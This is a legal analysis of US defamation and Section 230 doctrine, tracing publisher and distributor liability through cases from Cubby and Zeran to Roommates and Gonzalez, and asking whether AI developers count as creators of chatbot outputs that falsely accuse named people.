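# Publisher and distributor liability, and whether AI developers author their systems' outputs

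## Publishers, distributors and conduits, and what Section 230 changed

Defamation is the legal wrong of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement. In the United States, liability for defamation depends a good deal on the part each person played in spreading the statement. The law treats a newspaper that prints an accusation differently from the shop that sells the newspaper, and treats both differently from the telephone company whose lines carried the reporter's call. Since 1996, a federal statute, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, has changed how these rules apply online. It shields websites and other internet services from liability for what other people post on them, but not for what they create themselves.

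Generative AI makes that last distinction hard to apply. A chatbot composes its answer when a user asks, and the answer may be false and seriously harm a named person. No one, including the developer (the company that trained the model and offers it to the public), wrote or read the answer before it appeared on the user's screen. Whether Section 230 protects the developer depends on whether the law counts that answer as information provided by someone else. This section covers the older categories first because the statute and most of the arguments about AI take their vocabulary from them.

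### Three roles at common law

The usual statement of what a plaintiff must prove in a defamation case comes from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American case law that judges often follow. Seltzer quotes its four elements in *Software & Internet Law*: a false and defamatory statement about the plaintiff, an unprivileged communication of it to a third party, fault amounting at least to negligence, and either actual harm or a kind of statement for which the law does not require proof of harm. Lawyers call the second element "publication", and telling one other person is enough to meet it.

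Under § 578 of the Restatement, someone who repeats a defamatory statement is liable as if they had originally published it. A newspaper that prints a reader's letter accusing a dentist of fraud cannot avoid liability on the ground that the reader wrote it. The paper is a publisher because it chose what to print, and it is liable for the contents much as the author is. The dentist must still prove fault, but need not show that the editor knew the accusation was in that day's edition.

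Section 581 makes an exception for distributors, such as booksellers, libraries and newsstands, which only deliver or transmit what a third person has published. A distributor is liable only if it knew or had reason to know of the defamation, for example because someone had complained.

A telephone company does even less. It carries whatever its callers say without selecting any of it, and the law almost never holds such a conduit liable. Judges use the word "conduit" loosely and sometimes apply it to booksellers too. The distinction matters because a bookseller who learns of a libel and keeps selling the book may be liable for it, while a telephone company ordinarily would not be.

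The knowledge requirement for distributor liability has a constitutional basis. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for possessing an obscene book whether or not they knew what was in it. The Court thought it "altogether unreasonable to demand so near an approach to omniscience". Under such a rule, a bookseller would stock only books he had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books as well as unlawful ones. *Smith* was a criminal case, but five years later the Court observed in *New York Times v. Sullivan* that fear of damages may inhibit speech more than fear of prosecution does. Later courts applied the reasoning in *Smith* to libel.

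### CompuServe and Prodigy

In the 1990s two courts in New York had to decide which of these categories a computer network belonged to. The first case was *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), which Seltzer reprints in edited form. CompuServe sold subscribers access to thousands of information sources and more than 150 discussion forums. One forum, on journalism, carried a daily newsletter called Rumorville USA. An independent company managed the forum under contract with CompuServe, and that company had a contract with the newsletter's publisher, Don Fitzpatrick Associates, which accepted "total responsibility" for the contents. Fitzpatrick's firm loaded each issue onto CompuServe's computers, where approved subscribers could read it at once. CompuServe had no opportunity to review it beforehand and took no share of the newsletter's fees.

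According to the plaintiffs, Rumorville ran several items in April 1990 about a new rival called Skuttlebut and one of its developers, Robert Blanchard. The newsletter suggested that people at Skuttlebut had accessed its stories "through some back door", wrote that a television station had "bounced" Blanchard, and called Skuttlebut a "new start-up scam". Blanchard and his company sued CompuServe and Fitzpatrick.

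The federal court likened CompuServe to a for-profit library. CompuServe could refuse to carry a publication, but once it agreed to carry one, it had little or no control over the text, and it could no more examine every issue than a newsstand could. The court therefore asked whether CompuServe knew or had reason to know of the statements. The plaintiffs had no evidence that it did, so CompuServe won without a trial. Their closest allegation was that someone had warned CompuServe about possible hacking by people connected with Skuttlebut, but such a warning would not have informed CompuServe of what Rumorville was printing.

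Prodigy lost on fairly similar facts four years later. On 23 and 25 October 1994, an unidentified user posted messages about the brokerage Stratton Oakmont on Money Talk, Prodigy's widely read financial bulletin board. One called a stock offering "100% criminal fraud", and another described the firm as a "cult of brokers who either lie for a living or get fired". Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy as the messages' publisher.

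Prodigy aimed to be a family service. It issued content guidelines and ran software that scanned every posting for offensive language. It also used "Board Leaders", who enforced the guidelines and could remove messages with an emergency delete function. One of its directors had compared it in print to a newspaper. Prodigy answered that its users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to review by hand, and that it had long since stopped doing so, but it produced no documents showing the change.

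Judge Stuart Ain held in *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995) that Prodigy was a publisher. He agreed with *Cubby* and wrote that bulletin boards should generally be treated like bookstores and libraries, but he distinguished Prodigy because it advertised its control over content and exercised it by deleting messages for offensiveness and "bad taste". It did not matter to him that this control was incomplete. He also found that the Money Talk Board Leader acted as Prodigy's agent, despite a disclaimer of agency in their contract. In response to the concern that other networks would now stop policing their boards, Ain wrote that the market might well pay a network for its extra control and the extra legal exposure that came with it.

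Still, under these two rulings, a network that wanted to limit its risk would have done best to stop moderating. CompuServe reviewed nothing and could be liable only for what it knew, while Prodigy, because it moderated its boards, was as answerable as a newspaper for posts that perhaps nobody on its staff had read. Prodigy screened for bad language and bad manners, which have little to do with whether a claim about a stockbroker is true, yet the screening made it a publisher for the purposes of defamation law.

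### The words of the statute

Congress passed Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, the following year. The conference report, quoted in X Corp.'s *Brief in Opposition* (2026), lists overruling *Stratton Oakmont* as one of the bill's specific purposes. The central provision, § 230(c)(1), is one sentence with three elements.

Section 230(c)(1) protects any "provider or user of an interactive computer service". The definition of such a service includes any system that gives multiple users access to a computer server. It also includes "access software providers", whose tools filter, choose, digest or reorganise content.

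Section 230 blocks claims that would treat a provider or user of an interactive computer service as "the publisher or speaker" of someone else's content. To decide whether a claim does this, judges look at the duty the defendant allegedly broke and give little weight to the plaintiff's label for the claim. If the defendant could meet that duty only by monitoring or removing other people's posts, the claim fails. If the company promised to take a post down and then did not, the claim may survive, because the duty comes from the promise.

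This protection applies only to "information provided by another information content provider". An information content provider is anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information, so a service that helps create it loses the protection.

Section 230(c)(2) also protects a service that voluntarily and in good faith removes or restricts material it considers objectionable. Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, and since 2018 it has not barred certain sex-trafficking claims. It has no exception for state defamation law, which it overrides where the two conflict.

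### What happened to distributor liability

Section 230(c)(1) mentions publishers and speakers but not distributors, and within two years of its enactment a plaintiff had based a case on that omission.

On 25 April 1995, six days after the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City, someone posted an advertisement on an America Online (AOL) bulletin board for T-shirts with tasteless slogans about the attack. The contact listed was "Ken", with the home number of Kenneth Zeran in Seattle, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran could not change the number because he ran his business from it. He called AOL the same day, and an employee assured him that AOL would remove the post, but new ones kept appearing. By 30 April he was receiving an abusive call about every two minutes. The next day a radio announcer in Oklahoma City read out the first post and urged listeners to call the number, and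 Zeran received death threats.

Zeran sued AOL but not the anonymous poster. He argued that Section 230 had abolished only publisher liability, and that AOL was a distributor whose liability remained because his calls had given it the knowledge that makes a distributor liable.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Chief Judge Wilkinson rejected this for the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Virginia. He relied partly on the meaning of "publisher". Every defamation claim requires publication, so he reasoned that everyone liable for defamation is in that sense a publisher, and that distributors are publishers held to a more lenient standard of fault. Once AOL received a complaint, it had to make a publisher's decision about whether to keep, edit or withdraw the post.

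He also reasoned that liability on notice would require a service to investigate each complaint quickly and make a legal judgment about whether the post was defamatory. Because the service could be liable for leaving a post up but not for taking it down, it would tend to delete on request, and anyone who disliked a message could suppress it just by sending a notice. Moderation would again increase legal risk, because a service that screened its boards would learn of more doubtful posts and so face more claims. Other federal appeals courts have followed Wilkinson.

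Justice Clarence Thomas took up Zeran's argument more than twenty years later, in *Malwarebytes, Inc. v. Enigma Software Grp. USA, LLC* (2020). He agreed that the Supreme Court should not hear that case, which concerned filtering software, but urged it to examine the statute in a suitable one. He wrote that courts had "discarded the longstanding distinction" between publisher and distributor liability (quoted in Law & Crime). He noted that *Stratton Oakmont* had used "publisher" and "distributor" as contrasting terms, and that Congress, responding to that case, used only "publisher". Section 502 of the same Act also imposed liability on people who knowingly display obscene material to children, even if someone else made the material (also discussed in *Justice Thomas Lays Blueprint for Supreme Court to Limit Section 230*). If Congress had wanted to end both kinds of liability, he argued,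 it could have written that no provider "shall be held liable", as it did in the next paragraph, (c)(2).

Defenders of *Zeran* have several replies. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Justice Thomas Writes a Misguided Anti-Section 230 Statement*, objected that Justice Thomas had written without briefing from the parties. According to Techdirt's *Clarence Thomas Doesn't Like Section 230, Adding To His Anti-Free Speech Legacy* (2020), the two congressmen who wrote the provision, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, have long maintained that the *Zeran* court read it correctly. TechFreedom's *Justice Thomas Garbles Section 230 in Unwarranted Judicial Commentary* argues that basing liability on knowledge gives a site a reason not to look at what its users post.

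X Corp., formerly Twitter, has given the fullest reply, though it has an obvious stake in the answer. Two young men sued Twitter because it left sexual videos of them as minors online for nine days after the first report. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Section 230 barred the claims over the delay in removal. It let two other claims proceed, one about the design of Twitter's reporting tools and one about its duty to alert a national child-protection centre. When the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, X Corp. argued that every federal appeals court to consider the question had read the provision as *Zeran* did. It added that Congress had repeatedly amended the statute without changing that wording, and that a 2002 House report had approved the courts' reading. On this view, knowledge affects when a duty arises,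 but the duty is still a publisher's. Senator Josh Hawley (2026) filed a brief on the other side, arguing that Congress had meant to preserve the distinction between publishers and distributors.

Thomas's textual argument is stronger than thirty years of agreement among the lower courts would suggest. Wilkinson's technical sense of "publisher" is real, but Congress was responding to a judge who had just used the word in the narrower sense. *Zeran* is much harder to challenge on the statute's purpose, because liability on notice would bring back much of the problem Congress set out to remove. The Supreme Court declined to hear *John Doe, et al., Petitioners v. X Corp., fka Twitter, Inc* (2026) on 18 May 2026, according to its docket. That refusal does not decide who is right, and Reid recounts in *SCOTUS Passes on 230 Review in Doe v. Snap* that Justice Neil Gorsuch had joined Thomas in dissenting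 from an earlier one. For now, telling a website about a libel does not make it liable for a user's post. Whether a complaint to an AI company should count for more is a separate question.

### A defence to liability, not an immunity from suit

Lawyers commonly call Section 230 an "immunity", but until recently it was unsettled in the Ninth Circuit whether it gave immunity from suit or only an ordinary defence to liability. Government officials with immunity from suit have a right not to stand trial, and they can appeal at once if a judge denies it. A defendant with an ordinary defence can use it to win the case, but one who loses on it early must normally wait for the final judgment before appealing.

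The Ninth Circuit's *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), decided on 10 August, puts Section 230 in the second group. The appeal arose from thousands of lawsuits by individuals, school districts and states alleging, among other things, that Facebook and Instagram encourage addictive behaviour in the young. The trial judge had held that the statute blocked some claims but not others. Meta appealed immediately, and the three-judge panel dismissed the appeal for lack of jurisdiction.

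Meta's best textual argument rested on § 230(e)(3), which provides that "no cause of action may be brought and no liability may be imposed" under an inconsistent state law. Meta argued that because the second phrase already covers liability, the first should add something, namely a right not to face suit. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for the panel, replied that the first phrase might cover requests for injunctions and the second might cover orders by state agencies, or that Congress might have repeated itself to be safe. The whole sentence had entered the bill as one of several "minor modifications", which would be an odd way to create such a rare protection. Nguyen also pointed out that when Congress wants to spare defendants a trial, it writes "immunity from suit", as it has in other statutes. The Tenth Circuit had also concluded in 2016 that § 230 gives no right to avoid suit. The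 Ninth Circuit conceded that its earlier opinions had used "immunity" loosely.

A defendant can still ask for dismissal at the outset, and AOL defeated Zeran on the pleadings alone. But if the judge refuses, the defendant cannot immediately appeal as of right. It may need to hand over documents, prepare witnesses and go through a trial before a higher court considers whether Section 230 should have ended the case, and many companies would rather settle. An early appeal is now possible only if the trial judge chooses to certify a question for it, which the judge in Meta's litigation had earlier declined to do. According to The Next Web's *The Ninth Circuit let 2,400 addiction lawsuits proceed without touching Section 230* (2026), the court also refused to delay the first trial, with jury selection due two days later.

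In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, Sophia Cope (2026) of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, calls the ruling misguided and warns of long and costly suits for services large and small. The cost is real, and it falls hardest on small services that would eventually have won, but it is a better argument for amending the statute than for reading an unwritten right into it.

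Nguyen stressed that services still face liability for "the creation of content", and that a court must examine each claim and its factual context before it can apply the defence. A website that only hosted a stranger's post can often show from the complaint that it did not create the content, but a developer whose model composed the sentence may have to argue over who created it, using evidence about how the model works. If the trial judge is unpersuaded, the developer may have no right to appeal until after a verdict.

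## How the law decides who created online content, and Justice Gorsuch's remark

Any dispute over who created a piece of online content starts from two definitions in Section 230 that are hard to reconcile. One covers people who create or develop information, and they can be liable for it. The other covers companies whose software sorts and reworks information, and the statute protects them. Much of what software does to other people's words could fit either definition.

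### Two definitions that overlap

*Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* (1996) defines an information content provider as any person or entity "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information" online (§ 230(f)(3)).

"Responsible" is the vaguest word in the definition. Hosting a post cannot be enough to make a company responsible for it, or the statute would protect nobody, and under *Zeran* knowing what the post contains is not enough either. "In whole or in part" is clearer. It means two parties can both be providers of the same information, so a company does not avoid being a provider merely by showing that a user contributed. "Creation" covers simple cases such as writing a sentence or taking a photograph. "Development" should cover something more, since Congress used both words, but the statute does not define it.

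Section 230(f)(4) defines an "access software provider", one of the services eligible for protection, as a provider of software or tools that do any of a long list of things to content, including "pick, choose, analyze, or digest" it and "organize, reorganize, or translate" it. In ordinary speech, several of these are ways of making something new. Someone who digests a long report into a page writes the sentences on that page, and a translator chooses the words of the translation.

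Courts have had to decide when digesting and translating count as development, with little help from the statute's text. If they always counted, a company would lose its protection by doing the things that made it eligible, but if they never did, it could rewrite a user's post until it meant something quite different and call the result a digest.

### Roommates.com and material contribution

Most courts now start from a test Chief Judge Kozinski set out in *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008). Eleven Ninth Circuit judges heard the case, and three dissented in part.

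Roommate.com matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one, and had about 150,000 active listings. Before they could search or post, subscribers had to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children. They also had to state their preferences for a roommate on the same three points. They picked their answers from menus the company had written. The site displayed the answers on a profile page and used them to decide which listings each subscriber could find or receive by email. Registration ended with a box for "Additional Comments", where subscribers could write as much or as little as they wished. Some asked for white roommates, and one ruled out Black Muslims.

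Two fair-housing groups sued under federal and Californian laws against housing discrimination. Kozinski considered each part of the site separately, because a company can be a content provider for one part of a page and only a host for another. The company had clearly created the questions, since it wrote them. It was harder to decide who had created the answers, because subscribers had chosen them, but the company had forced them to choose. Kozinski compared this to an estate agent who tells a customer to say whether he is Jewish or find another agent. He held that the company had helped to develop the answers, and that Section 230 did not cover the search and email systems that used them to hide listings.

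The company objected that the subscriber took the last step before publication. Kozinski replied that pushing the last button before a film appears does not make the projectionist its sole producer.

Section 230 did cover the contents of the comments box, although they were often cruder, because the company published the comments as written, gave no guidance on what to put in them and did not press anyone to discriminate. The court left the trial judge to decide whether any of the unprotected conduct was illegal.

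To reach these results, Kozinski had to define "development". He acknowledged that the word in its broadest sense would cover almost anything a website does and leave no protection. He limited it to "materially contributing to its alleged unlawfulness", where "its" refers to the content. Under this material contribution test, the amount of editing matters much less than whether the edit helped to make the content unlawful. An editor who corrects the spelling of a libellous message keeps the protection, but one who deletes the word "not" from a message that a named person did not steal an artwork loses it, because the deletion makes an innocent message libellous.

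The textual support for the test is weaker than the opinion suggests. Kozinski cited a dictionary that defines development as "making usable or available", and a Wikipedia entry on web content that mentions gathering, organising and editing. Read literally, those definitions would cover many of the functions that § 230(f)(4) lists, so the test depends almost entirely on the limit he added. Judge Margaret McKeown, in dissent, accused the majority of rewriting the definition and of confusing two questions: whether the company had broken housing law and whether Section 230 applied. She was right that the test ties them together, since a judge must identify what is allegedly illegal before deciding who contributed to the illegality. Kozinski answered that under her narrower reading, "development" would cover nothing that "creation" did not already cover. His is the better argument, given that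 Congress wrote both words and added "in part".

Kozinski also told courts to resolve close cases in the website's favour. Otherwise, he wrote, sites would face "death by ten thousand duck-bites" from lawyers claiming that some feature had encouraged a user's wrongdoing.

### Carafano and the neutral tool

A site can offer users a menu of ready-made answers and still keep its protection under Section 230, as the Ninth Circuit held in *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com, Inc.* (2003). Someone impersonating the actress Christianne Carafano had created a profile of her on a dating site, Matchmaker. The profile gave her home address and implied that she wanted an unconventional sexual encounter, and she received threatening calls. The trial judge had denied Matchmaker protection because the company supplied part of the profile through a questionnaire with prepared answers.

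The Ninth Circuit disagreed. According to Stanford CIS (2003), it ruled that the questionnaire merely helped other people to act, and that standard answers made it possible to compile large amounts of data. In a passage that EFF excerpts, the court stated a very broad rule that a service keeps full protection if a third party willingly provides the "essential published content", whatever the service's editing or selection process.

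Five years later, in *Roommates*, Kozinski kept the result but narrowed the reasoning. The earlier opinion had implied that a dating site could never be liable for a profile, because a profile has no content until a user fills it in. He called that language "unduly broad". He thought the better explanation was that Matchmaker had provided "neutral tools", features that people can use for lawful or unlawful purposes. The menus had not encouraged the libel or made it more defamatory, and the impostor had broken the site's rules.

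Whether a tool is neutral in this sense depends on the legal claim. Kozinski wrote that a dating site could require users to choose their sex, race and religion from menus and still have a defence to a libel suit over their profiles, because the menus would not have contributed to any libel. Similar menus contributed directly to the alleged wrong in *Roommates*, where the complaint was that a housing service should not have asked such questions.

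### When software changes what it takes

In *Roommates* and *Carafano*, users typed or selected the offending information themselves. Two later appeals concerned search engines that automatically altered material they took from elsewhere.

Colin O'Kroley searched for his name on Google and found a result from the Texas Advance Sheet, a service that summarises court opinions. It showed the words "indecency with a child", then an ellipsis, then the name of a case he had brought, *O'Kroley v. Pringle*. He had never been involved in a case of that kind, but the Advance Sheet listed his case immediately after one about child indecency, and a reader who did not click the link would see the two run together. O'Kroley sued Google and others for $19.2 trillion.

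In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase, Inc*, Judge Sutton (2016) ruled for Google on behalf of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. Google's software had removed some spaces and changed the font, which he treated as ordinary editing, but it had not changed the words. The ellipsis that seemed to link O'Kroley to the crime was already in the Advance Sheet's preview of the case. Google had therefore not materially contributed to whatever was unlawful about the text, and leaving the result up after O'Kroley complained made no difference.

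Sutton was right to consider the ellipsis. Goldman's *Want To Scrub Google Search Results In The US?* reports that O'Kroley had argued that Google's algorithm created the damaging excerpt. If the software had joined two unrelated entries, the case would have been much closer to Kozinski's example of the deleted "not".

Search engines went further in *Marshall's Locksmith Service Inc. v. Google, LLC* (2019), which Chief Judge Garland decided for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Fourteen locksmith companies alleged that Google, Microsoft and Yahoo were filling their results with "scam" locksmiths, who used false addresses and local telephone numbers to pass as neighbourhood businesses. When a scammer gave a street address, the search engines marked it with a pin on a map. When the scammer's website mentioned only the Washington area and a 202 telephone code, the software allegedly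 chose a spot in the region for the pin.

Garland considered the street addresses a straightforward case because the search engine had shown the same information in another form. He noted that a search engine must translate a digital signal into words or pictures to display anything.

The approximate pins needed more explanation, since a pin on a particular block implies a location that the scammer's website never claimed. Goldman (2019), in *D.C. Circuit Issues Sweeping Pro-Section 230 Opinion*, calls this "faux precision". Garland gave two reasons for protecting these pins too. First, the scammer's information still limited where a pin could go. The search engines had added precision, but the scammer had claimed to be a Washington locksmith. Garland compared the pins to Yelp's star ratings, which reduce many customers' scores to one figure. Second, he considered the software neutral because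 it placed honest and dishonest locksmiths on the map by the same method. The plaintiffs had practically conceded this by alleging that the scammers "tricked" Google.

The first reason follows from the statute, which protects information that someone else provided. Neutrality is a weaker reason, because a program can treat everyone alike and still produce information that no one else provided. An example is a program that adds an invented criminal record to every name it is given.

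Garland did not go that far. In a footnote he declined to decide when a company that derives information from other information has "created or developed" it, since these pins stayed close to their source. He also rejected what he called the defendants' "remarkable suggestion" that Section 230 would protect them even if they made up locksmiths' addresses entirely. The court did not consider two stronger allegations. The plaintiffs had dropped on appeal their allegation that the companies altered results by hand for profit, and had left out of their complaint the allegation that the companies moved a scammer's pin to suit each searcher's location.

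### What Gorsuch said in *Gonzalez*

The Supreme Court discussed neutral tools at oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* on 21 February 2023. The family of a woman killed in the 2015 Islamic State (ISIS) attacks in Paris had sued Google, arguing that its YouTube service had aided the group by recommending its videos. The Ninth Circuit had ruled largely for Google, partly because YouTube's algorithm was a neutral tool that matched all kinds of videos to viewers' interests. Justice Thomas pressed the same point, asking how recommending ISIS videos to people interested in ISIS differed from recommending videos about Uzbek pilaf to people interested in pilaf. Eric Schnapper, the family's lawyer, answered that neutrality is not in the statute.

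Justice Gorsuch then tried to argue from the two definitions. He began with § 230(f)(4) and suggested that search engines typically pick, choose, analyse and digest content, and that doing so is normally protected. When Schnapper disagreed, Gorsuch asked him to assume it was true. He next proposed that § 230(f)(3) describes something different, so that a company becomes a content provider only by going beyond those functions, and asked Schnapper to assume that too.

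Gorsuch then turned to the neutral tools rule. He understood Schnapper to be arguing that the rule is wrong because artificial intelligence can generate some forms of content even when it follows neutral rules. For example, he said, "artificial intelligence generates poetry, it generates polemics today." He said that would go beyond picking, choosing, analysing or digesting, "and that is not protected", then added "let's assume that's right".

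Gorsuch's remarks led up to a question about YouTube. He saw three options for the Court. It could hold that YouTube generates its own content when it tells a viewer what is "up next", hold that a recommendation is more like picking and choosing, or send the case back because the Ninth Circuit had overlooked the possibility that neutral algorithms create content. He asked Schnapper what was wrong with the third option.

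Schnapper said the analysis was "not our theory" but that he preferred it to Google's. When Gorsuch asked whether it was correct, Schnapper said yes. He argued that an algorithm could create a catalogue of ISIS videos, and that the catalogue would be a new work even if other people had made every video in it, much as a compilation is under copyright law.

Gorsuch's remark about poetry and polemics was an assumption he made while describing another lawyer's argument, in a question about video recommendations. Press reports have often presented it as his conclusion that Section 230 does not cover AI output. Later that morning, he came close to adopting part of that assumption. In an exchange with Google's lawyer, Lisa Blatt, which Hendrix reproduces in *Transcript* (2023), Gorsuch, speaking for himself, objected that the words "neutral tools" appear nowhere in the statute. He added that "you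 can use algorithms as well as persons to generate content", and doubted that any algorithm is neutral, since most are designed to maximise profit.

Blatt agreed that sorting content does not create it, and that a service could, in the abstract, be liable for content that went beyond sorting. She denied that the Ninth Circuit had made neutrality its test. We can therefore fairly attribute to Gorsuch the view that automation alone does not turn a company's content into someone else's. He did not say whether a generated answer is closer to a digest or to a poem.

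His first premise also met resistance. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who followed Gorsuch in questioning Schnapper, objected that the family's position would make the statute defeat itself, because the sorting that qualifies a website for protection would also disqualify it. Schnapper answered that § 230(f)(4) concerned companies such as CompuServe and Prodigy, which in 1996 supplied customers with software on diskettes, and that YouTube was a different kind of service. Malcolm Stewart, for the federal government, took a middle position, arguing that a company that sorts content remains eligible for protection, but only from liability for what other people provide. He said Section 230 would not protect a job site that steered better-paid vacancies to white applicants, even if employers had written every listing. Stewart's reading fits the text best, because § 230(f)(4) only defines a type of provider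 and does not grant protection for each function it lists.

The Supreme Court did not settle these questions in its unsigned opinion of 18 May 2023. It had just rejected a nearly identical claim against Twitter under the anti-terrorism law, and the justices wrote that the family's complaint appeared to state "little, if any, plausible claim for relief", as quoted by Courthouse News. They therefore declined to address Section 230, vacated the Ninth Circuit's judgment and sent the case back to be reconsidered in light of the Twitter ruling. *Roommates* and the other appeals court decisions remained in force, and Justice Gorsuch's remark at oral argument is not binding on any court.

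## Is an AI system's output the developer's own content?

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about an accountant named Ada Quill, and it falsely answers that a court convicted her of fraud. Whether Section 230 blocks her defamation claim against the developer depends on who provided that information.

In *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT*, technology-policy scholar Matt Perault (2023) argued early that the developer would have no protection, predicting that courts would "likely find" large language models to be information content providers (quoted in ZDNET's *ChatGPT won't enjoy same protection under Section 230 as social media*). Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the statute, agreed. Cox told the Washington Post that "Section 230 will not be a defense" when ChatGPT creates content that someone later challenges as illegal. Judges give little weight to what a legislator thinks a statute means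 decades after its passage, so the argument has to rest on the statute's text.

The argument has three premises: no source contains the statement about Quill, the developer's system composed it, and composing a statement means creating it at least "in part".

### Whether anyone else provided the information

The premise that the statement has no source rests on how language models work. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) explains that a model learns to imitate a huge body of text but does not generally copy from any one work. It builds an answer by repeatedly predicting likely next words from the prompt and the answer so far. For someone who appears often in the training text, such as Richard Nixon, the result can be accurate. For less familiar people, the model relies on statistical association. One version of ChatGPT stated that Mark Lemley,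 a co-author of the paper, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. He had not, but he had written academic articles about trade secrets, which may be where the association came from.

Jess Miers made the opposing case in Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Protect ChatGPT And Other Generative AI Tools* (2023). She argued that the model produces nothing until a user prompts it, and that its output derives from text other people wrote. In her view, the output is closer to a search engine's excerpt, which the Sixth Circuit protected in *O'Kroley*, than to a newspaper article. Miers worked at the time for the Chamber of Progress, an industry coalition whose partners included Meta, Apple, Google and Amazon, according to Hendrix's *Generative AI, Section 230 and Liability* (2023).

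She had a point about wording. Section 230 protects "information", and a translation can carry someone else's information in words that appear in no source, so new wording alone does little to show that the content is the developer's own. But in the claim about Lemley, the information was new too. Other people had written that he studied trade secrets, but as far as anyone knows, nobody had written that he stole any. A user who only asks what Quill has done does not provide the accusation either. The premise therefore holds for invented claims if it refers to the claim and not just the wording.

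### Whose composition it is

No employee of the developer wrote the sentence about Quill or could have predicted it. In *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, Brown (2026) asks whether the chatbot itself might count as the separate information content provider. The statute defines a provider as a "person or entity", a term that fits software awkwardly, and Quill could not sue a chatbot. The law professor Eugene Volokh objected in his 2023 paper *Large Libel Models?* that immunity for AI libel would "completely cut off any recourse for the libeled person, against anyone".

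Section 230 left Kenneth Zeran with no practical remedy either, but the person who had posted his phone number was still liable. When an AI system invents an accusation, there is no other speaker to whom the law could shift responsibility.

Miers has since changed her mind. Now a law professor at the University of Akron, she told Brown that chatbots are "tightly controlled, expressive systems reflecting the intentions of their developers", and that developers are at least partial creators of the output. "Intentions" is too strong, since presumably no developer wanted its chatbot to report a false conviction. Control is the better ground, because the developer selects the training text, adjusts the model's behaviour and decides whether it consults web pages before answering. Whether the developer should have foreseen a particular falsehood bears on fault, which Quill must prove separately.

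The words "in whole or in part" mean that a developer can be responsible for an output even if the user contributed to it. This responsibility does not depend on copyright, which in the United States requires a human author. A company may be legally responsible for an output that has no author for copyright purposes.

### Composing and digesting

Defenders of protection can answer that the statute expects some protected services to compose content, since § 230(f)(4) covers software that will "digest" or "translate" content. Several pieces follow the argument in Miers's 2023 article, including Reason (2023) and Techdirt's *Hawley, Blumenthal Team Up To Push Nonsensical AI/230 Bill*. But that definition determines only which services are eligible for protection, and a digest is someone else's information only to the extent that its content comes from the source. Under the material contribution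 test, an accusation that appears in the summary but not in the source is the summariser's own content.

The defenders' practical argument is harder to dismiss. Brown warns that some companies, especially small ones, would find the legal risk too great and that consumers would lose useful tools. Perault shared some of this concern, writing that developers face a "compliance minefield" without protection, according to GZERO Media's *Section 230 won't be a savior for generative AI*. Public Knowledge replies in *Sorry Sydney* that a shield would give companies the benefits of a barely tested technology while everyone else bore the costs.

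*Zeran* rested on a similar fear of losing lawful speech. A developer that blocks a false claim about Quill does not silence any user. But it might refuse to discuss named people at all, and readers would then lose true information about politicians and swindlers along with the false. That loss would be a reason for Congress to write a new protection, which Miers now favours, but it does not make the existing protection apply.

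### A rule that follows the source text

Henderson and colleagues reject both general immunity and general liability. They argue that whether Section 230 applies depends on the system's design, and they separately consider a basic model, a system that can only quote, one that retrieves documents before it answers, and one trained further on people's ratings of its answers. On this approach, the more an output draws on identifiable third-party text, the stronger the developer's claim to protection.

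They also ask courts to consider what each rule would encourage developers to build. General immunity would remove a reason to spend money on accuracy, while general liability could punish careful developers as heavily as careless ones. Developers train models on human ratings to discourage harmful answers, but this training also gives them more influence over what the model produces. A court that treated this influence as proof of authorship would repeat the mistake of *Stratton Oakmont* by discouraging developers from reducing harm.

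The drawback is that finding out how far a sentence depended on a source is expensive, because the parties may need records of what the system retrieved and experts to interpret them.

### Five versions of one accusation

The table applies the three positions to Quill's case. Perault takes the "authorship" position, Miers took the "digest" position in 2023, and Henderson and colleagues take the "source text" position. None of them discussed Quill, so the entries are inferences.

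| How the accusation arose | Authorship | Digest | Source text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user wrote it and asked for a spelling check | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| The model quotes a web page accurately | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| The model summarises a page and drops the word "not" | Not protected | Arguably protected | Not protected |
| The model invents it | Not protected | Protected | Not protected |
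| The user asked for a false story | Partly protected | Protected | Uncertain |

A model that checks spelling may regenerate every word of the user's message, so a rule based only on which machine produced the text would absurdly make the developer an author. In any case, an editor who corrects spelling, as in Kozinski's example, keeps the protection. When the system quotes a page, choosing that page is the kind of selection § 230(f)(4) describes, and Quill can sue whoever wrote the page.

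Dropping the "not" is almost exactly Kozinski's example of an edit that forfeits protection. The page reported that she was not convicted, so its author cannot have provided the opposite claim, even though a defender of the digest theory could call the change an unintended error by a neutral program. Applied to the invented conviction, the digest theory comes close to the suggestion about made-up addresses that Garland found "remarkable" in the locksmiths' case.

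The false story is the most difficult case. The user supplied the accusation of fraud, and if the model only puts it into a sentence, the damaging part is the user's. But a model asked for a story will probably add details that nobody else supplied, such as a weeping client and a sum of money. Miers thinks liability is hard to justify when a developer has reasonable safeguards and a user deliberately gets around them. That seems fair, but the definition of a content provider makes no allowance for safeguards. Eric Goldman has suggested, in a passage Brown quotes, that the law may come to treat the model and user as "some kind of co-creators".

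### Meta's advertising tools

In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms*, Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, considered a situation somewhat like the false story. The plaintiffs had lost money in a pump-and-dump scheme, in which fraudsters talk up a cheap share and then sell their own holdings. They blamed Facebook and Instagram advertisements that promoted fake investment groups. One appeared to show Savita Subramanian, a senior strategist at Bank of America, promoting a group that claimed daily returns of 30 to 40 per cent.

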